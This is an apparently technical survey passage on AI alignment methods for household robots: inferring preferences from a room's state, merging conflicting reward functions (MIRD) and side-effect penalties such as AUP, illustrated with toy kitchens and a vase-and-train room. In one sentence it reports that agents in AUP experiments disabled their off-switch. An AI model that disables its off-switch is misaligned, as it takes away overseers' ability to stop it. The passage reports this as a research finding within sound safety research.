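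Their model prompts a language model to summarise the earlier arrangements as a list of acceptable places for each kind of object, then uses the list together with what is already on the shelves. It reproduced people's arrangements better than the other models did. In general, models that used both sources did better than those that relied on one. Ramachandruni and Chernova note that methods that use only the current scene do poorly when it contains few objects. RLSP has a similar weakness when it assumes a very short history, because little has happened that could leave evidence of people's preferences.

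The data also suggest that a single state is a noisier signal of preferences than the gridworlds imply. People were less consistent from one arrangement to the next than the hand-written rules in earlier datasets. One person put the peanut butter on different shelves at different times, though they preferred it next to the bread. A robot that saw only one of these arrangements, and assumed every jar was placed deliberately, would infer preferences the person doesn't have.

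An object's place also doesn't reveal why somebody put it there. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four reasons: practical use of space, habit and convenience, grouping related things, and common sense about what belongs where. A method like RLSP could use these as features, which would help a robot tell which arrangements matter. For example, the robot should leave a pan beside the stove if the cook hangs it there to reach it every day, but it can put a jar almost anywhere if the jar is at the front only because someone used it last.

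Language models can use general knowledge to make such judgements, and RLSP has none. A model trained on text about homes can guess that Alice wants her vase whole without reconstructing her walks around the room, and it could make the same guess about a vase she never passed. But it would be guessing from what people in general want, so it would do worse with a house of cards that Alice has left up only because she hasn't had time to clear it away. The tidying benchmarks score where a robot puts things and do not test which things it would avoid knocking over.

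## Merging conflicting rewards and keeping options open across them

Alice tells her kitchen robot that she wants avocado toast, but she has almost always chosen cake. A method that learns from her words may infer with high confidence that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices infers with equal confidence that she prefers cake. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, use this example to ask what a robot should believe when two reward functions conflict. Perhaps Alice only said she wanted toast to impress her friends, or perhaps she wants to eat healthily and gives in to cake in weak moments. The robot can't tell which of the two methods relies on a bad assumption.

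The same problem arises when a stated reward conflicts with one that reward learning by simulating the past (RLSP) has inferred from the state of a room. Adding the two rewards commits the robot to a single compromise. Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead build a distribution over rewards from them, which preserves uncertainty about what the correct reward is. They then use a variant of attainable utility preservation (AUP) to keep the robot able to pursue any likely reward.

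### Why multiplying the evidence can fail

The textbook way to combine two pieces of evidence is to multiply their likelihoods. If $\tilde\theta^1$ and $\tilde\theta^2$ are the weights of the two reward functions and $\theta^*$ those of the true reward, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta^* \mid \tilde\theta^1, \tilde\theta^2) \propto p(\theta^*)\, p(\tilde\theta^1 \mid \theta^*)\, p(\tilde\theta^2 \mid \theta^*)$$

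as long as the two sources err independently. This works well if the model of each source is right. Two reward functions that fit one kind of data equally well may fit another kind differently, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, provide a framework for comparing sources in this way. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treated rewards that a designer had written separately for several environments as observations of one true reward. *Mavrl* (2026) still follows the Bayesian approach, with a separate likelihood for each type of feedback, so that nobody has to balance the types by hand.

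Multiplying the two models' probabilities causes problems when one model is confident but wrong. Suppose toast, cake and pasta are equally likely at first to be what Alice wants. Her words alone would give toast a probability of about 99%, pasta 1% and cake 0.001%. Her past choices alone would give cake about 99%, pasta 1% and toast 0.001%. Multiplying the two gives pasta a probability of 83%, even though each source made it very unlikely.

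A better model of Alice would solve this, but one is hard to get right. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she hasn't noticed a cheaper packet. A robot that assumes she compared both packets will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. In the worst of the paper's cases, the robot's estimate moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. The paper tested only demonstrations, but RLSP can make the same error. It treats the state of a room as Alice's choice among all the states she could have reached, so a mistake about the rules of the environment or the length of her history gives it the wrong set of alternatives.

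Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore use a broader distribution that includes both original rewards and a range of others between them. It is hard to decide how broad to make the distribution. A very broad one is likely to contain the true reward but gives the robot little guidance.

### Four properties of a useful distribution

A robot that is unsure of the true reward has to earn what reward it can now, learn more about what people want, and remain able to act on what it learns. It can't finish learning first, because a household robot should be able to bake a cake without knowing how people like their walls painted. Earlier algorithms that did all three needed a lot of computation and had only worked where the robot couldn't lose options. Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead asked what properties a distribution over rewards would need to help a robot choose good questions and preserve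 options, and arrived at four desiderata.

**The distribution should allow for separate errors in each feature.** Each reward function is a list of weights, one for each feature of a state. If errors are rare and independent, at least one of the two weights for each feature is probably right, so the distribution should include every list that takes each weight from one source or the other. Two lists that differ in ten places can be combined in 1,024 ways.

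**Include intermediate trade-offs.** An assistant is booking a flight for Alice, who has asked for the shortest one. It represents this request as a weight of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Alice has usually preferred cheap flights in the past, which suggests −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The best flight depends on how much an hour of her time is worth:

| Flight | Best if an hour is worth |
|---|---|
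| $1, 9 hours | less than $0.25 |
| $2, 5 hours | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6, 2 hours | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9, 1 hour | more than $3 |

Alice's request implies that an hour is worth $9 to her, while her past choices imply about $0.11, so they favour flights at opposite ends of the table. The recombinations (−1 for both features, or −9 for both) put an hour at $1 and favour the $2 flight. None of these four rewards favours the $6 flight, which might well be the one she wants. The distribution should make all four flights possible so that the assistant has a reason to ask her which she prefers.

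**The merge should be informative where the sources agree.** If both rewards lead a robot to wash dishes with soap, it should not have to ask about soap or preserve the option of washing without it. The strong form of this requirement applies to each feature separately, even if the rewards disagree about everything else. The medium form applies only when both rewards lead to the same behaviour overall, and the weak form only when every recombination of the rewards also leads to that behaviour.

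An agent following rewards drawn from the distribution should reproduce the behaviour of each of the two original rewards about equally often. Otherwise a penalty averaged over the distribution will protect one behaviour much more than the other.

Informativeness conflicts with allowing for errors, because two sources can agree and both be wrong, for instance if the same person supplied both and misunderstood the environment. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, give the example of someone who confuses two switches and so rewards the robot for pressing the wrong one. They argue that there may then be no single true reward that suits both her picture of the environment and the real one. Their robot works out which outcomes she probably expected and asks about any it can't achieve. In grids of up to 144 squares, the average number of questions it needed was at most about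 14 for any grid type and size. A simplified form of inverse reward design, which asked no questions, violated between 0.9 and 6 of the person's expectations on average.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Mixing the two lists of weights seems the obvious way to get rewards between them. Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) mixes the behaviours instead, and then looks for rewards that would explain the mixture. It borrows from inverse reward design the assumption that a reward function works well in the environment its designer had in mind, but allows the two rewards to have been right for different tasks. To draw one reward from the distribution, the algorithm takes four steps:

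1. It draws a number *b* between 0 and 1.
2. It simulates a set of runs in the environment. Each run follows the first reward with probability *b* and the second reward otherwise, using a noisily rational agent like the Alice of RLSP.
3. It pools the runs and treats them as demonstrations by a single person.
4. It finds the one reward function that best explains the whole pool, using a standard method of inverse reinforcement learning.

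Repeating this with new values of *b* produces as many sample rewards as the robot needs. If *b* is close to 1, the sample leads to nearly the same behaviour as the first reward, and if *b* is about a half, it leads to a mixture.

The main theorem concerns the average feature totals of a run, such as how many cakes it produces or how many vases it breaks. Write $\mathcal F^{\theta}$ for the totals that result from following reward θ. For every reward in the MIRD distribution,

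$$\mathcal F^{\theta^*} = \alpha\,\mathcal F^{\tilde\theta^1} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal F^{\tilde\theta^2}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

A fraction α of the pooled runs comes from the first reward and the rest from the second, so the pool's totals equal this weighted average. The method in step 4 always finds a reward whose totals match those of its demonstrations. The new reward therefore leads to the same average, provided the agent following it is as noisy as the simulated one.

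So if both original rewards lead to the same total for some feature, every sampled reward does too. MIRD is the only method tested that is informative in this strong sense, which matters for side effects. Suppose one reward counts only apples and the other only pears. A robot can fetch three apples, three pears or two of each, but it will break a vase if it fetches both kinds. Following either reward alone leaves the vase whole. The sum of the rewards is 4 for the mixed load and 3 for the others, so a robot that maximises the sum breaks the vase. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use a similar abstract example to prove that sums and mixtures of weights can fail in this way. Nearly all of MIRD's simulated runs leave the vase whole, so the reward inferred from them must favour whole vases, as long as the vase's condition is one of the features.

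A further theorem limits how badly the robot can do. The true return is a weighted sum of feature totals, so the return from following any sampled reward lies between the returns from following the two original rewards. If following one original is truly worth 10 and following the other is worth 4, no sample leads to less than 4, which is also the worst result of choosing one of the originals at random. The guarantee applies when the robot follows a single sampled reward, and does not automatically extend to planning with an average of many samples. It also does not prevent harm that both original rewards would cause.

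The flight example shows a weakness of inferring rewards from behaviour. If half the simulated bookings are for the $1 flight and half for the $9 flight, the inferred reward has to rank both above the two flights in between. With only cost and time as features, it can do this only by giving both features positive weights, which implies that Alice likes spending money and sitting on planes. This reward reproduces the pooled behaviour for this set of flights, but it would pick a nine-hour flight for $9 if one became available. MIRD's rewards are suitable for the environment in which the algorithm inferred them, but in a new environment the distribution needs to contain the true reward itself.

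### The variant and the simpler methods

MIRD-IF ("independent features") changes only the simulation step, where runs can follow any recombination of the two lists of weights, in random proportions, instead of only the two originals. This adds the $2 flight to the simulated bookings. If half the bookings are for that flight and half for the $9 one, the reward that best explains them ranks the $6 flight highest, so the variant covers the trade-off that the recombinations missed. However, it loses the strong and medium forms of informativeness, because a recombination may produce behaviour that neither original reward would.

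Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared both versions with five methods that work directly on the weights:

- The sum adds the two lists, with a trade-off weight, and treats the result as certain.
- The Gaussian method multiplies two bell curves, one centred on each list. The result is centred halfway between them, and its width is the same however much the sources disagree.
- Mixed inputs are weighted averages of the two lists, with random proportions.
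- Mixed recombinations are weighted averages of all the recombinations.
- Uniform recombinations give every recombination the same probability, with nothing in between.

| Method | Informative | Allows for separate errors | Includes intermediate trade-offs | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | medium | no | no | no |
| Gaussian | no | yes | yes | no |
| Mixed inputs | medium | no | no | roughly |
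| Mixed recombinations | weak | yes | yes | roughly |
| Uniform recombinations | weak | yes | no | yes |
| MIRD | strong | no | no | yes |
| MIRD-IF | weak | yes | yes | yes |

Mixed inputs are informative in the medium sense. If one behaviour is best under both original rewards, it is also best under any weighted average of them, because a behaviour that beat it under the average would have to beat it under at least one of the originals. The same argument shows that mixed recombinations are informative in the weak sense. Mixed inputs would cover all four flights, but they fail in general because, with more than two features, a single proportion has to set every trade-off at once. They also leave out some recombinations, such as (0, 0, 1), which is not a weighted average of (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1).

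Mixing behaviour helps most with balancing the two rewards. Suppose one reward gives 1 for toast and the other gives 0.1 for cake. A weighted average favours cake only if more than 91% of the weight is on the cake reward. With the distribution of weights used in the experiments, this happens about 20% of the time, so toast is favoured four times as often just because its reward is on a larger scale. MIRD instead simulates the behaviour each reward leads to. A robot rewarded only for cake will usually make cake whether the reward is 0.1 or 1, unless the reward is so small that noise outweighs it.

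A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports adding the preferences of different people when each person's preferences are correctly specified, because maximising a fixed weighted sum then leads to an outcome that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off. Here, both rewards are supposed to describe the same person, and at least one is wrong, so the theorem doesn't justify adding them.

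### Penalising actions instead of plans

To preserve options, the robot considers how much attainable value each action would destroy, averaged over the rewards in the distribution:

$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_R\big[\max\big(Q_R(s,\varnothing) - Q_R(s,a),\, 0\big)\big]$$

Here ∅ is the no-op action, as in AUP. The sampled rewards replace AUP's random auxiliary functions, and only losses count. The robot then chooses the action with the highest value of

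$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\text{Impact}(s,a)$$

AUP instead subtracts its penalty from the reward, so a robot that plans ahead counts every penalty it will incur later and can reject a whole plan because of the last step. Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted the robot to start such a plan and pause just before destroying an option, since by then it may have learned more about what Alice wants. They therefore left the reward unchanged and applied the penalty only when the robot chooses its next action.

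Suppose the robot can turn flour into dough, and dough into either cake or toast. Alice wants one of the two, with equal probability. The dish she wants is worth 1, the other is worth nothing, and the task ends when either is ready. With γ = 0.98 and λ = 1, the robot faces these choices:

| Ingredients | Action | Expected value | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flour | Make dough | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
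| Flour | Do nothing | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Dough | Make cake | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Dough | Do nothing | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |

So the robot makes dough, which is useful either way, and stops. If the same penalty were part of the reward, the robot in this example would either finish the plan or never start it, depending on λ. Baking the cake would be worth 0.01 at the current λ, so the robot would go through with it. With λ above about 1.02, baking would have negative value, and the robot would have no reason to make dough.

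Pausing makes sense only if somebody will answer. The robot values doing nothing as if it will act on the next step, so waiting always seems to lose just 2%. It then makes the same comparison on the next step and waits again. In this example, it never bakes anything unless it becomes more than 98% sure which dish Alice wants. The rule also leaves out the possibility that the dough may go stale in the meantime, because doing nothing has zero impact by definition.

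Counting only losses also has drawbacks. In the AUP experiments, agents with such a penalty disabled their off-switch, and nothing in this version would discourage that. Because the rule averages losses, it also does little to protect something that matters only under an improbable reward. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) minimises the worst-case loss, instead of the average, over the rewards that fit the evidence. But with a distribution as broad as the Gaussian one, almost any action does badly under some possible reward, so a robot that minimised the worst-case loss might never act.

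### Tests in a simulated kitchen

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the rule in a small grid called Cooking, where the robot can move, cook or do nothing. Cake and avocado toast both require dough, while pasta uses flour directly, and none of these steps is reversible. The features are the amounts of flour, dough, cake, toast and pasta. They ran each test with five random seeds, a discount factor of 0.98 and, except when varying it, a penalty weight λ of 1. They wrote the input rewards by hand, except for one that came from RLSP.

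In the first test, one reward gave 3 for cake and the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. If both large weights are mistakes, Alice wants pasta, and the robot should save the flour. The robot saved it under MIRD-IF, the Gaussian method and both methods that use all the recombinations. Under MIRD and mixed inputs, it made dough, which ruled out pasta. Under the sum, it made dough and then cake or toast, because a robot that is certain of its reward has no reason to keep options open.

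Making dough is a failure if the distribution should allow for separate errors. It is a success if the distribution should preserve what the sources agree on, since neither original reward would lead the robot to make pasta. Krasheninnikov and colleagues score the results both ways, so the test shows the trade-off between the two desiderata but not which one a designer should prefer.

The test with RLSP started in a kitchen that already contained a cake. RLSP, which treated all past states as equally likely, inferred a weight of about 0.1 on cakes and close to zero on everything else. The hand-written reward gave 1 for cake and nothing for the other dishes. Since the two rewards agreed, the robot should have made another cake without accounting for toast or pasta, and it did so with every method except the Gaussian one. That method gave cake an average weight of about 0.55 with a standard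 deviation of 0.71, which implies a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cakes. The robot therefore made none, so that it could still satisfy Alice if she wanted fewer.

In the last test, the researchers set the reward for toast to 1 and varied the reward for cake from 0.01 to 0.7 and λ from 0.01 to 5. The robot should make dough and stop. The researchers plotted the most common outcome of the five runs at each setting and did not give overall success rates.

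| Method | Cake against toast, with some reward for pasta | Both rewards favour cake (one from RLSP) | Toast reward larger than cake reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | makes cake or toast | makes cake | always makes toast |
| Gaussian | saves flour | makes no cake | about equally reliable at every cake reward |
| Mixed inputs | makes dough | makes cake | makes toast more often than MIRD |
| Mixed recombinations | saves flour | makes cake | less reliable than mixed inputs |
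| Uniform recombinations | saves flour | makes cake | makes toast more often than MIRD |
| MIRD | makes dough | makes cake | most reliable, but sometimes does nothing |
| MIRD-IF | saves flour | makes cake | second to MIRD, and sometimes does nothing |

MIRD-IF did slightly worse than MIRD in the last test because the recombinations are unbalanced. Of the four, two favour toast (including the one that rewards both dishes), one favours cake, and one favours neither.

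The robot leaves the flour alone because some samples penalise dough, although neither original reward does. If all the simulated runs in a sample happen to produce toast, inverse reinforcement learning may explain this with a negative weight on cake and dough as well as a positive weight on toast. This error makes the robot more cautious, but the same step protected the vase in the example with apples and pears. Inferring rewards from behaviour can add preferences that neither source contained, and these may be right or wrong.

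Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend MIRD when the robot has to act on the distribution and MIRD-IF when it matters more to include the true reward. If preserving options is the only aim, they say uniform recombinations also work well. These may be more practical, because MIRD requires solving a new inverse reinforcement learning problem for every sample. They expect this could take too much computation in larger environments, where the robot would need neural networks to infer each reward. They did not test whether any of the distributions helps a robot ask better questions.

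### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to take AUP's auxiliary rewards, or the distribution of future tasks, from a full distribution over rewards inferred from the state of the environment. The cake test comes closest, but RLSP contributed only a single estimate, and the spread in the distribution came from combining that estimate with a hand-written reward. Both favoured cake, so the test involved no conflict and no option worth preserving. Shah and colleagues sampled a full distribution in their early trials of RLSP, but they reduced it to its mean before the robot used it.

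*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) proves that the trade-off in the delayed specification game holds for any distribution over bounded rewards, so the theory poses no obstacle. The practical obstacles are the slow, noisy sampling and the need for suitable features. Krakovna and colleagues object that providing these features adds to the designer's work. Their uniform distribution over goal states avoids this extra work.

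A full distribution over reward weights might correct RLSP's failure with the far-away vase, where its best estimate of the weight on a broken vase was close to zero for lack of evidence. The weight would keep roughly the spread of the prior, with about half the samples favouring a whole vase and half a broken one. Breaking the vase would cause a permanent loss under the first half, while leaving it whole would lose almost nothing under the second, since the robot could always break it later. With a high enough λ, the penalty would make the robot go around the vase, even though its average estimate of Alice's preference was still close to zero.

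## One room scored by each formulation

No neutral test compares penalties with inference, so it helps to score every formulation in the same room. The room and numbers below are made up for illustration, and nobody has run this as an experiment.

A robot's stated reward covers only reaching a door. A vase stands on the shortest path. Nearby, a toy train is running on a nearly flat battery, and there is one spare on a shelf. The train will stop for good unless it gets the spare before the robot reaches the door. Afterwards, the resident might want to use the vase, use the spare battery in a torch, or run the train. The robot can take the short route through the vase, the long route around it, or the long route with a stop to deliver the battery. In the table, 1 means a task is still possible at the end and 0 means it isn't.

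| Course of events | Use the vase | Use the torch | Run the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Long route | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Short route | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Long route with delivery | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To keep the arithmetic short, the scores below count each ability once, at the end of the route, and do not discount future tasks. The robot and the resident can do the same three tasks, so counting either one's abilities gives the same scores.

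### Equal weights and inferred weights

With each task weighted at a third, the basic future-task reward is 2/3 for the long route, 1/3 for the short route and 2/3 for the delivery. The delivery scores no higher than the plain long route because losing the torch cancels out gaining the train. Krakovna and colleagues raise a similar objection to penalising lost empowerment, because an agent could destroy one option, create another, and leave the total unchanged.

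The baseline filter lowers the delivery's score to 1/3, the same as for breaking the vase. The train would have stopped anyway, so the robot gets no credit for keeping it running, but it still loses credit for the torch.

Now suppose the robot infers its weights from the state of the room. The vase is whole although the resident walks past it every day, somebody has already changed the train's battery once, and the torch is at the back of a drawer. Say the weights are 0.45 for the vase, 0.05 for the torch and 0.50 for the train. Reward learning by simulating the past (RLSP) would not produce these numbers directly, because it infers rewards for features, and some of those rewards are negative. Probabilities of future tasks can't be negative, so someone would have to decide how to convert the rewards into probabilities.

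| Scoring rule | Long route | Short route | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, unfiltered | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Equal weights, baseline filter | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Inferred weights, unfiltered | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Inferred weights, baseline filter | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Inferred weights, penalty on absolute change (lower is better) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The robot's behavior also depends on the stated reward. In the six-square room, going through the vase earned a reward of 8.1 and going around it earned 6.56. If delivering the battery takes two more steps, the reward falls to 5.31. With equal weights, the robot avoids the vase once the weight on future tasks is above 4.6, but it never delivers the battery. With inferred weights and the filter, a weight of 3.4 on future tasks is enough to protect the vase, but the robot still never delivers the battery. It does so only under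 the unfiltered score with inferred weights, at any weight on future tasks above 3.1.

The delayed specification game also counts attainable value without a filter, but the weight depends on when the resident will say what she wants. If the designer knows only the average delay, *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* recommends assuming the same chance of a correction at every step, because this adds the fewest assumptions. Suppose a future task is worth 10, as much as reaching the door, and the discount is 0.9. With an average delay of five steps, the weight is roughly 6.4 and the robot delivers the battery. With fifty steps, the weight is about 1.5 and the robot breaks the vase.

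### Why better weights are not enough

The inferred weights are right about the train, but neither the filter nor the penalty on absolute change lets the robot act on them. The filter ignores gains over doing nothing, so the delivery counts only as a small loss of torchlight. Taking the absolute value penalizes gains as well as losses, so the delivery scores worse than breaking the vase. If the robot became certain that the resident cared only about the train, the penalty for keeping it running would rise from 0.55 to 1.

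The figure of 0.55 depends on continuing the comparison with doing nothing until the train has stopped. If attainable utility preservation (AUP) compared outcomes only one step ahead, the penalty would be 0.05, for the torch. The robot would still have no reason to make the delivery, because lowering the penalty doesn't add a reward for it.

Better weights help if the designer includes the train in the stated reward. Suppose she adds a reward of 3 for a running train and sets the weight on future tasks to 10. The two extra steps lower the robot's score by 1.25. Under the filter, giving up the torch lowers it by another 3.3 with equal weights but by 0.5 with inferred weights, so the robot makes the delivery only with inferred weights. The absolute-change penalty would prevent the delivery even with inferred weights, because it would be 5.5.

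Removing the filter would solve the problem in this room, but the robot might then interfere with things the resident means to do. If the train were a sandwich that she was about to eat, the zeros and ones would be the same, so without a filter only the weights could make the robot save the train but leave the sandwich alone. RLSP might well get this wrong because it assumes that the resident planned only up to the moment the robot arrived, so it could infer from a sandwich still on the plate that she wanted to keep it.

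Changing the baseline has the same drawback. Alamdari and colleagues' losses-only reward compares the final state with the starting state. At the start, the train is running and the spare battery is on the shelf, so all three tasks are possible. Letting the train stop therefore counts as a loss, and the scores with inferred weights are again 0.50, 0.05 and 0.95. Their worst-case reward doesn't help, because it depends only on the task that fares worst. Every route leaves at least one task impossible, so all three score zero.

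### Adding credit for another person's gains

A robot can penalise its own losses and still receive credit for improving somebody else's position. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, did this in the experiments with water vats. Apart from a constant scale, their reward is

$$R_{\text{stated}} - \alpha\,(\text{robot's average loss}) + \beta\,(\text{other person's average net change})$$

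Both averages use the same random reward functions. The value of the other person's position is based on what the robot itself could achieve from there. The robot can learn how much being trapped lowers this value because it gets stuck whenever it enters a vat during training.

When nobody was inside, 0.7% of vats survived with the credit for others but no penalty on losses, and 99.2% survived with both terms. When the trapped person was away from the robot's route, a robot without the credit never went to help, and one with both terms freed the person in 99.8% of episodes. In another grid, each hammer blow broke every adjacent vat, and the robot walked further to a spot where it could free the person without also breaking an empty vat.

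In the room with the train, let α and β both be 1. With equal weights, the robot's loss from the delivery is 1/3 and the resident's net change is zero, so the delivery scores −1/3 and the robot leaves the battery on the shelf. With inferred weights, the delivery scores −0.05 + 0.45 = 0.40, so the robot delivers the battery if α and β are large enough to outweigh the delay.

The comparison suggests why random rewards were enough for the vats. Freeing a trapped person lets them reach more places, which helps under almost any reward function. Using up a battery to keep a train running helps only someone who prefers the train to the torch, so the robot needs evidence about what the resident wants. Tong and colleagues did not try inferred rewards. Their credit for others also does not guard against interference. If the resident were about to eat the sandwich, the credit could reward the robot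 for interfering to preserve tasks that need it.

Adding RLSP's reward directly to the stated reward also produces the delivery, as it did in the battery experiments by Shah and colleagues. This method doesn't measure anyone's abilities, so no filter can block the gain, but it doesn't protect a vase that RLSP has no evidence about.

### A vase that nobody passed

Suppose the vase stands in a corner that the resident never had a reason to cross. Its survival is then weak evidence about her preferences, as in the experiment with the far-away vase, and the inferred weight on the vase task falls to zero. Rescaling the other weights to sum to one gives 0.09 for the torch and 0.91 for the train. Under the filter, the long and short routes now both score 0.09, so the robot takes the short one and breaks the vase. The absolute-change penalty for the short route is also zero.

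The delivery still gets the higher unfiltered score, and the vase stays intact only because the robot happens to take the long route. If the robot could deliver the battery and then walk through the vase, it would get the same score and arrive sooner.

A simple repair is to mix the inferred weights with equal ones:

$$w_{\text{mixed}} = 0.7\,w_{\text{inferred}} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{3}$$

This restores a weight of 0.1 for the vase. Multiplying the two sets of weights, as Bayes' rule would suggest for independent evidence, would not restore it, because zero times a third is zero. The last column of the table gives the weight on future tasks that makes the long route better than the short one under the filter.

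| Source of weights | Vase | Torch | Train | Weight needed to protect the vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4.6 |
| Inferred, vase on a busy path | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 3.4 |
| Inferred, vase nobody passed | 0 | 0.09 | 0.91 | none is enough |
| The row above, mixed with 30% equal weights | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 15.4 |

In Shah and colleagues' tests, a uniform distribution over Alice's starting points also saved the vase, but only because some of those points led past it. Mixing in equal weights would protect a vase even if no plausible starting point led past it. In the battery environment, the robot still delivered the battery under the uniform distribution, but it ended up with a tiny positive weight on the train losing charge. This happened because Alice might have let a train run down when she could have given it a battery.

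### The cost of mixing

Mixing in equal weights makes the robot protect things that nobody wants. The torch's weight rises from 0.09 to 0.16, although nothing in the room has made the torch more likely to be used. The vase's weight is still low, so the designer also has to raise the weight on future tasks to 15.4, which increases the penalty for every other loss. Under the filter, the penalty for giving up the torch is then about 2.5, compared with 0.17 when the vase stood on a busy path and a weight of 3.4 was enough. A designer who asked for the train to keep running would have to offer a much larger reward to get the battery delivered.

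Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the same trade-off when merging rewards. Here, the share of equal weights sets the balance. A share of 30% amounts to a belief that there is a 30% chance the room gives no useful guidance, and the designer cannot tell from the room whether that figure is right.

The way she lists the future tasks matters too. If there were 100 tasks and only one needed the vase, splitting a total weight of 0.3 equally among them would give that task 0.003. But if every possible state of the room were a goal, and the vase was whole in half of them, the same total would put 0.15 on states with a whole vase. Using every state as a goal therefore protects the vase much more, though nobody would ask for most of those arrangements. Krakovna and colleagues trained the network version of the future-task method on goals drawn from a store of 100 states the agent had visited, rather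 than from all possible states, so the distribution of goals depended partly on where the agent had explored.

AUP draws its auxiliary functions once and keeps them, so an unlucky draw can remove the protection altogether. If it drew five tasks from the mixed weights, there would be a 59% chance that none of them needed the vase, and the robot would then break it without a penalty. With 30 draws, the chance falls to 4%. Five random functions were enough in the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, but each of those functions gave a reward to every state, so most kinds of damage could change the reward attainable under most of them. The future-task method avoids the problem by drawing new tasks at every step, which makes its estimate noisy but correct on average.

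### The published formulations side by side

The published formulations differ in the same choices that changed the scores in this room. In the table, "own" means the formulation measures what the agent itself could still achieve. Apart from AUP's tests in SafeLife, all the evidence listed comes from small grids, most of them built to show one particular behaviour.

| Formulation | Whose ability counts | Reward distribution | Baseline | Gains | Evidence |
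|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | own | every state equally likely as a goal | inaction, from the start or stepwise | ignored | small puzzles |
| Future-task reward, basic | own | every state equally likely as a goal | none | rewarded | avoids side effects in small grids, but takes the sushi |
| Future-task reward, filtered | own | every state equally likely as a goal | inaction from the start | ignored | avoids both in small grids; less reliable with a neural network |
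| AUP | own | random rewards, or one learned from images | inaction at each step | penalised | five gridworlds and SafeLife |
| Delayed specification game | own | any bounded distribution | drops out | rewarded | used to grade AUP in two gridworlds |
| Considerate reward | other people's | supplied by the designer | none, or the starting state | rewarded, or ignored with the baseline | Craft-World and other small grids |
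| Human power | other people's | every listed goal counts equally | none | rewarded | an earlier version, in one small grid |
| Random rewards with credit for others | own, and one other person's | random rewards | inaction at each step | own ignored, other person's rewarded | six small grids with vats |
| RLSP plus stated reward | nobody's | one reward inferred from the state | none | rewarded if the inferred reward favours them | five small environments |
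| Merged rewards with a losses-only AUP | own | built from two conflicting rewards | inaction at each step | ignored | one cooking grid |
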